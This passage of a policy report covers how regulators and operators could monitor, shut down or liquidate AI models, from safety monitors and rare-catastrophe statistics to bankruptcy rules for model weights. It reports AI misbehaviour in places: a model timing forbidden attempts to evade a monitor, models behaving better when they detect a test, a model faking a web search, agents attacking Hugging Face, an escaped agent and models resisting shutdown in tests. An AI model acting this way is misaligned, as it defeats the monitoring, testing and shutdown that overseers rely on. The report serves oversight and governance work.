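In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested ways to catch a bad answer while the model is still producing it. They had a second model score each step of the answer for safety or correctness. They then compared a simple rule, which raises an alarm when the score falls below a fixed level, with more elaborate sequential tests. On mathematics problems, the simple rule caught fewer wrong answers than the sequential tests but caught them earlier, about halfway through the answer.

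The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset using a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another using a general-purpose safety model. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs less computation, the answering model's own confidence in its words. With a false alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using this signal caught around half the wrong answers in mathematics, compared with over 90% for those using a dedicated scoring model.

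These experiments concern wrong answers and harmful text, and none covers the decision to withdraw a model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had yet used such sequential methods to judge whether evidence is good enough for governance decisions. The methods are well established statistically but largely untested for shutdowns.

### Catastrophes too rare to count

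Counting incidents works only if some incidents are tolerable. For a catastrophe, even a record of zero incidents is weak evidence of safety. If an event has not happened in *n* independent tasks, its rate per task, *p*, is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it follows from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small.

An operator therefore needs about 3 million tasks without a catastrophe to show that the rate is below one in a million. Even that is not very reassuring, because if each catastrophe costs $50 billion, a rate of one in a million means an expected loss of $50,000 per task. Showing in the same way that the expected loss is below one cent per task would take about 15 trillion tasks without a catastrophe.

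Near misses happen more often than catastrophes and can give an earlier warning. Suppose a catastrophe requires an agent to attempt a forbidden action and a monitor to miss it. If the agent makes such an attempt in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, a catastrophe happens in fewer than 1 in a million tasks. By the rule of three, the operator could be 95% confident of the first figure after 30,000 tasks without an attempt, and of the second after planting 300 forbidden actions and confirming that the monitor caught them all. The operator could then be at least 90% confident that both figures hold.

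This shortcut assumes that the monitor catches the agent's real attempts as reliably as the planted ones. A capable model might make an attempt only when it predicts that the monitor will miss it, and the combined estimate would then be far too low. Near misses can also be hard to interpret, because a rise in blocked attempts may mean that the model is getting worse or that the monitor is improving. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests tracking several measures together, including missed severe actions, the time taken to contain problems, and the share of unsafe actions that monitors stop before they have any outside effect.

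Operators also have to act on near misses. A rule that treated unauthorised communication as a reason to pause could have applied to OpenAI's agents weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, if the company had been looking for such communication.

### How well tests predict behaviour after release

Tests before release can set the starting probability of danger, but only roughly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI measured how rough such tests are for its own models. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They later compared the results with the new model's behaviour after release.

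When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, this simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while those tests were right 54% of the time, slightly better than chance.

The simulation was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In the worked example, the unacceptable rate is three times the tolerable one, so an underestimate that large could make an unacceptable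 model look safe.

Models can often tell when someone is testing them, which matters for shutdown decisions because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations. The simulated conversations in the study looked much more like real ones.

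The simulation cannot rule out rare disasters either. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Testers can try to provoke such failures, which may show that a model can do something terrible but provides little evidence of how often it would happen.

### Who supplies the evidence

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, including logs, internal tests and complaints, and they lose money if it leads to a shutdown. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents". Developers may also not know how other firms use their models unless those firms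 tell them.

Public incident databases partly fill the gap, but each uses its own criteria, and one participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Databases that rely on news coverage will miss many harms that journalists find dull and many that happen inside companies. They also seldom record how many tasks a system completed without trouble. Their counts can show what kinds of harm to look for, but a regulator should not use them in a sequential test as if they were complete.

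A biased source can still provide strong evidence if its report is much more likely when the model is dangerous than when it isn't. The figures below are invented to show the reasoning.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the model is dangerous | Chance if the model is acceptable | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer calls the model safe | 90% | 99% | 0.9 |
| The developer reports a serious flaw itself | 10% | 1% | 10 |
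| A rival reports a serious flaw | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| An employee risks their job to warn a regulator | 20% | 1% | 20 |

The developer's reassurance hardly changes the estimated probability of danger, because the developer would probably offer it whether or not the system was dangerous. Its admission of a flaw is much more informative. If a regulator initially put the probability of danger at 0.1%, the rival's report would raise it to about 0.3%, and the employee's warning would raise it to about 2%. Of the two, only the warning would justify a shutdown at a 1% threshold.

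Regulators can make a rival's report more useful by reproducing the flaw themselves, because the rival's motive then matters much less. People may still disagree about how dangerous the flaw is, as they did over Fable 5. Regulators should also check whether several reports share a source, since five companies that have all heard about the same jailbreak provide little more evidence than one.

Employees can see internal tests that no outsider can, but they may know only some of the facts or have a grievance. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. This protection makes staff more likely to report a dangerous model, but it may also lead to more mistaken reports, so a regulator still has to investigate.

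Collecting data routinely would be better than waiting for someone to come forward. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink improved on a system of voluntary reports by using health organisations' records. An AI regulator could similarly randomly sample developers' logs while protecting users' privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends adding reports from users, trusted researchers and business partners to catch what automated monitoring misses. It also advises operators to write down how many false alarms and missed incidents they will tolerate.

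### Who has to prove what

In most civil cases, a claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than false. That standard minimizes expected losses only when wrongly shutting a system down would cost as much as wrongly leaving it running. A regulator that had to prove by this standard that a system would cause harm could not shut down one with a 40% chance of causing $50 billion in damage.

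Lawmakers could solve this by changing what the regulator must prove. For example, a statute could allow a shutdown if the chance of catastrophic harm is at least 1%. A judge could then ask whether the evidence makes it more likely than not that the chance is that high. Judges would still have to weigh rough estimates, but they could ask where the starting probability came from and how much each piece of evidence should change it.

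Alternatively, the law could require the developer to prove that its system is safe. There is a good argument for this, since the developer has the logs and chose to release the product. But the rule of three shows how hard it is to prove that a very rare event will not happen, so a strict requirement could amount to a ban. It would be fairer to require the regulator to present specific evidence of danger, and then require the developer to answer it. If the developer refused to hand over relevant logs, the regulator could count the refusal against it.

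A short stop is useful mainly because it gives people time to investigate or fix the problem. If a week of competent testing finds nothing, danger is less likely, and the regulator should usually let the system back online. An official who keeps a model offline on the original suspicion, without running any tests, is treating a temporary measure as permanent.

Secret evidence makes it harder to check whether a shutdown is justified. Even when officials have good reason not to publish a flaw, they can usually show it to the developer, which needs the details to fix it. Evidence that they share with no one should carry less weight, because an official who wanted a shutdown for political reasons might claim to have evidence that doesn't exist.

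In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy training site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Constitution entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. An AI developer could make the same argument against an order that took away its property, though a court might not treat every suspension as a loss of property.

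For classified evidence, the UK sometimes uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent the excluded party in closed hearings. Once they have seen the evidence, they can challenge it but generally cannot discuss it with that party. A special advocate in an AI case would need an independent technical expert, because a lawyer could not easily tell whether a jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Without revealing the jailbreak technique, officials could publish evidence such as how many times they tried it, how often it worked and whether weaker models could do the same tasks.

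## Carrying out a shutdown or liquidation

Whoever receives a shutdown order has to work out which copies of the model the order covers and who has access to them. A hosted model may run on several companies' servers at once, and an agent built on it may be halfway through a payment when the order arrives.

### Choosing where to stop a system

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level. At each level, a stop can be narrow or broad. The table applies this approach to a model that runs in the cloud.

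| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Developer or cloud platform | Close one account | Refuse every request |
| Agent software | The business running the agent | Remove one tool or password | Halt all its agents |
| Model | Developer or cloud platform | Switch off one version | Switch off every version |
| Chips and power | Data center operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole site |
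| Network | Internet and network providers | Block one internet address | Cut links between many addresses |

Closing an account or blocking an address may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require companies that have never worked together to impose several broad stops at once. Officials therefore need to know in advance whom to call at each company and how to check that the stop has worked.

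Within a company, engineers would normally block new requests first, because that takes effect at once. They then have to decide what to do about unfinished tasks. If they stop an agent after it has charged a customer but before it has recorded the order, staff have to sort out a payment with no matching order. Letting every task finish could take hours, which is unacceptable if the agent is attacking someone.

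The engineers should also cancel any passwords the agent held and look for programs it has started elsewhere, since these can keep running without the model. Unless the order requires deletion, they should keep the weights and logs for investigators. Someone outside the team should then send test requests and check that the servers are idle. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) found that some models have resisted being shut down in tests, so none of these steps should depend on the model's cooperation.

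### Copies that stay in use

A developer cannot recall model weights once they have been published or leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people who already had the files could keep them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adds that the developer cannot decommission the systems that others build with such weights.

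Authorities can still make published weights harder to find, or ask cloud companies not to run them. These steps may stop a business that wants to obey the law, but probably not a criminal with their own hardware. Any shutdown condition for such a model therefore has to apply before its weights are published.

A model can also stay in use inside the company that withdrew it. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not bar Anthropic's American employees from using the models. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved a model that the public could not use. An order meant to end all use would have to name internal research, tests and training runs as well as public access. It should probably let a small team keep running the model in isolation, because otherwise nobody can find out what went wrong.

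Customers may also have trouble finding every use of a restricted model. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig warned companies that such a model might be built into internal tools or autonomous agents, where employees use it without logging in to it.

### Hospitals and software

A sudden shutdown can harm people who have never heard of the model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. Stopping one AI model would usually affect fewer systems, but the damage would depend on what the model does. If a model that writes doctors' notes stops, doctors can write their own for a week, but losing a model that sorts scans by urgency may leave an emergency waiting among routine cases. The hospital therefore needs a manual way to sort scans and staff who have practised it.

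When Fable 5 went offline, it affected other companies' products the same day. According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, Vercel, which offers developers many models through one service, suspended Fable 5 for all users and said it did not know if or when the model would return.

When a shutdown cuts customers off from a model, the usual remedy is a fallback model that takes over. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early plan for responding to incidents with frontier models, recommended falling back to a previous model, especially in safety-critical uses. It also suggested service credits or compensation for customers. A fallback works best if the customer has already tested it, because instructions written for one model may produce worse results with another. An older model from the same developer may share the flaw that caused the shutdown, and it will also become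 unavailable if the developer closes. A hospital would be safer with a fallback from a different supplier, though it would have to pay to maintain and test both models.

Customers can do some of this planning themselves. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to have a plan for any shutdown. A useful plan would list every product that depends on each model, how long the organisation could manage without it, and who may approve the switch to a fallback.

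### Notice and the retirement of GPT-4o

Notice gives customers time to test a replacement, but an emergency order may leave no time for that. Routine retirements are easier to plan. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after 641 days, 451 of them as the default model. OpenAI also offers temporary access to some earlier models to business and university customers whose work relies on them, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

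OpenAI had said that nothing would change in the API "at this time", but four days after the retirement it removed the API version that had followed updates to GPT-4o in the app. Developers could still use a version fixed in November 2024, but Wu found no fixed copy of the removed version. So a business that had built its product around the model's later behaviour had no exact replacement, even though a model called GPT-4o was still available.

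Wu analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Users valued how it interacted with them and the relationship they had built with it, and many doubted that newer models were an adequate substitute. Wu collected only posts with the campaign's hashtag, so the study explains why people objected but not how many users agreed.

### When a companion disappears

The loss can be much more personal for people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases since 2023 in which a platform changed, restricted or ended an AI companion. Companies gave users no adequate warning in 20 cases and no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in 22.

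For 19 of the cases, the researchers used software to search about 7 million Reddit posts and comments for signs of distress. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12%, though the plausible range includes no change. Expressions of loneliness increased much more sharply when companies offered no practical help. The study measured what online communities wrote, not users' clinical health, and it probably overrepresents changes that caused a public outcry.

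Users who received inadequate warning did not clearly react worse at first, but their signs of depression rose faster over the following two weeks. This suggests that companies should offer help as well as notice. They should also say clearly whether the change is permanent. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix their companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

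The closure of Embodied, a US robot maker, shows how little protection customers may have. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Embodied's robot Moxie, a companion for children aged 5 to 10, cost $799 and reached tens of thousands of American families. Moxie needed a constant connection to the company's cloud service. In December 2024, an investor withdrew from a funding round at the last minute. Embodied then announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024).

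Embodied's *Closing FAQs* offered a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children, but no refunds or support staff. The company's terms of service allowed it to end the service without notice. Do and colleagues still count Moxie, Embodied's robot, among the cases with adequate warning, so their figure of 20 cases with inadequate warning is, if anything, too low.

Embodied told customers that nobody could replicate the cloud service locally, but it later released OpenMoxie, software meant to preserve the robot's basic functions. Yang and colleagues criticise it as a last-minute fix that was technically difficult for families and came without support. They also showed 72 US adults a video of children upset by the closure, and the participants were almost evenly divided on whether such a service should have to continue. Some participants suggested building robots whose basic functions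 work offline. This is the most practical answer because it does not require a failed company to keep paying for servers.

### What a trustee or liquidator does

If a US company goes into Chapter 7, the bankruptcy procedure for liquidation, a trustee takes over from its managers. The trustee must collect the company's assets, turn them into money, investigate its finances and finish as quickly as the interests of creditors and others allow. A court can let the trustee run the business for a limited time. In Chapter 11, the existing managers usually stay in charge and have similar duties to creditors. A UK liquidator has much the same job as a Chapter 7 trustee.

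These duties encourage trustees to act quickly. One trustee quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Bourbon, Monet, and Tax Credits Find a Niche Market in Bankruptcy* wants to "get money to creditors as fast as I can". An AI company's servers also cost money every day, so a trustee with little cash may have to switch the product off before finding a buyer.

The law sets the order in which creditors get paid. Secured lenders are paid first, but only from the assets they have a claim on. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by priority debts. These include recent wages, up to $17,150 per employee, some taxes, and claims by consumers who paid in advance for something they never received, up to $3,800 each. Ordinary suppliers and business customers share what remains, and shareholders receive money only if everyone else has been paid in full.

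Suppose a trustee sells everything an AI company owns, including its weights, for $42 million, and one lender has a claim on all of it.

| Order of payment | Amount due | Paid | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lender | $30 million | $30 million | $12 million |
| Costs of the bankruptcy | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Recent wages | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Priority taxes | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |
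| Unsecured creditors | $50 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Shareholders | Whatever remains | $0 | $0 |

The unsecured creditors get 10 cents on the dollar. They would get nothing from a rival bidder who offered $37 million and promised never to publish the weights, so they would have a strong reason to oppose this safer buyer, even though its bid was only 12% lower.

The amounts that creditors and shareholders recover vary widely. At Ambri, a battery company, lenders bought nearly all the assets in 2024 with a $9.5 million credit bid, giving up debt instead of paying cash. Unsecured creditors who accepted a settlement shared $1.5 million, and the others got nothing, according to ElevenFlo. A lender to an AI company could also use a credit bid to acquire the company's model weights. By contrast, ElevenFlo's *Creativemass* reports that a financial software company paid its unsecured creditors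 in full in 2025, and that shareholders expected to recover about 45% of their investment.

### Weights and user data at auction

*Rethinking Asset Sales* (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2025) says trustees and managers have an "overarching duty to maximize value". An AI company's most valuable assets may be its weights and its users' conversations, and deleting either to protect the public would usually reduce what creditors receive. A judge can approve a lower bid if there is good reason to consider it the best one. To justify this on safety grounds, someone would have to present evidence, and creditors would probably object.

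The company can sell only what it owns. Lowenstein Sandler notes that a bankrupt business often controls its own adaptation of a model, while someone else may own the original. Courts have held that a company may need the owner's consent to transfer a non-exclusive licence. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* adds that in some US courts, including those covering Delaware, a bankrupt company may also be unable to keep a licence that it could not transfer without consent. Almost no precedents exist for AI, and Builder.ai's bankruptcy did little to settle these questions.

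Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* warns that creditors could lose money if a company's stored data is not valued, but that selling the data to a buyer who wants to train a language model creates conflicts with privacy law. If a company promised never to transfer personal information, US bankruptcy law requires the sale to respect that promise unless a court appoints an ombudsman to advise it on privacy and then approves an exception. This rule would have done little for Moxie's owners, because Embodied's terms let a buyer take over their data.

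Regulators keep some power during a bankruptcy. Filing for bankruptcy stops most creditors from suing, but it does not stop a government agency from enforcing safety laws. In *Midlantic v. New Jersey* (1986), a toxic waste case, the Supreme Court held that a trustee cannot abandon property in violation of laws that protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A court might apply this to a trustee who could no longer afford to guard dangerous model weights, but only if a law already treated them as a hazard. The US government can also block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but no similar review covers a sale to a careless American buyer.

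### Wind-down plans

Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest US banks have had to submit plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could close without causing a wider crisis. In 2016 regulators judged that the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, were not credible. If a bank does not fix its plan, regulators can require it to hold more capital, restrict its growth and eventually make it sell parts of its business.

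The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects many smaller firms to plan too. Its guidance asks them to decide:

- which events would trigger a wind-down
- how long closing would take and how much cash it would require
- which staff and suppliers they would need until the end
- how they would tell customers

Firms should also test the plan, for example by rehearsing the first days of a closure. Investment firms must normally hold capital worth at least a quarter of their annual fixed costs, and keep at least a third of that amount in cash or other liquid assets. If a firm's capital falls below the minimum for an orderly closure, the FCA normally expects it to start winding down unless it has a credible prospect of recovering soon. But in 2022 the FCA found that many firms were still at an early stage of planning and had not worked out their cash needs properly.

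AI developers face much weaker expectations. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) finds few requirements for companion makers to have continuity plans or wind-down procedures. Voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests preparing to tell people why a system is going offline, what they can use instead and whom to contact. Do and colleagues propose that platforms assess the risks to users before changing or ending a companion. These proposals would help users but would not ensure that a failing developer has enough money to guard its model weights.

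A wind-down plan for a frontier developer would have to protect:

- the weights, including backups and copies held by partners, until a new custodian takes them or someone verifies their deletion
- the pay of security staff, who could easily find work elsewhere once layoffs begin
- monitoring for misuse, for as long as anyone can use the model
- logs and safety tests that investigators or a new owner may need
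- users' data, with time for people to export or delete it
- essential customers, such as hospitals, while they move to a fallback

The developer would need to keep the money for an orderly shutdown where its lenders can't take it, perhaps in a separate trust. Builder.ai's lenders took most of its cash before it could close in an orderly way. If the UK formula for investment firms applied to a developer with $1.2 billion in annual fixed costs, the developer would need $300 million in capital, including $100 million in liquid assets. The liquid assets would cover only one month of fixed costs, and finding a safe buyer could take longer.

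A small start-up could not afford a reserve this large and usually would not need one. If it builds an app on someone else's model, a plan for notice, refunds and data exports may be enough. A frontier developer's reserve should depend more on how dangerous its weights would be in the wrong hands than on its revenue, because a thief can still use them after the company stops earning revenue.
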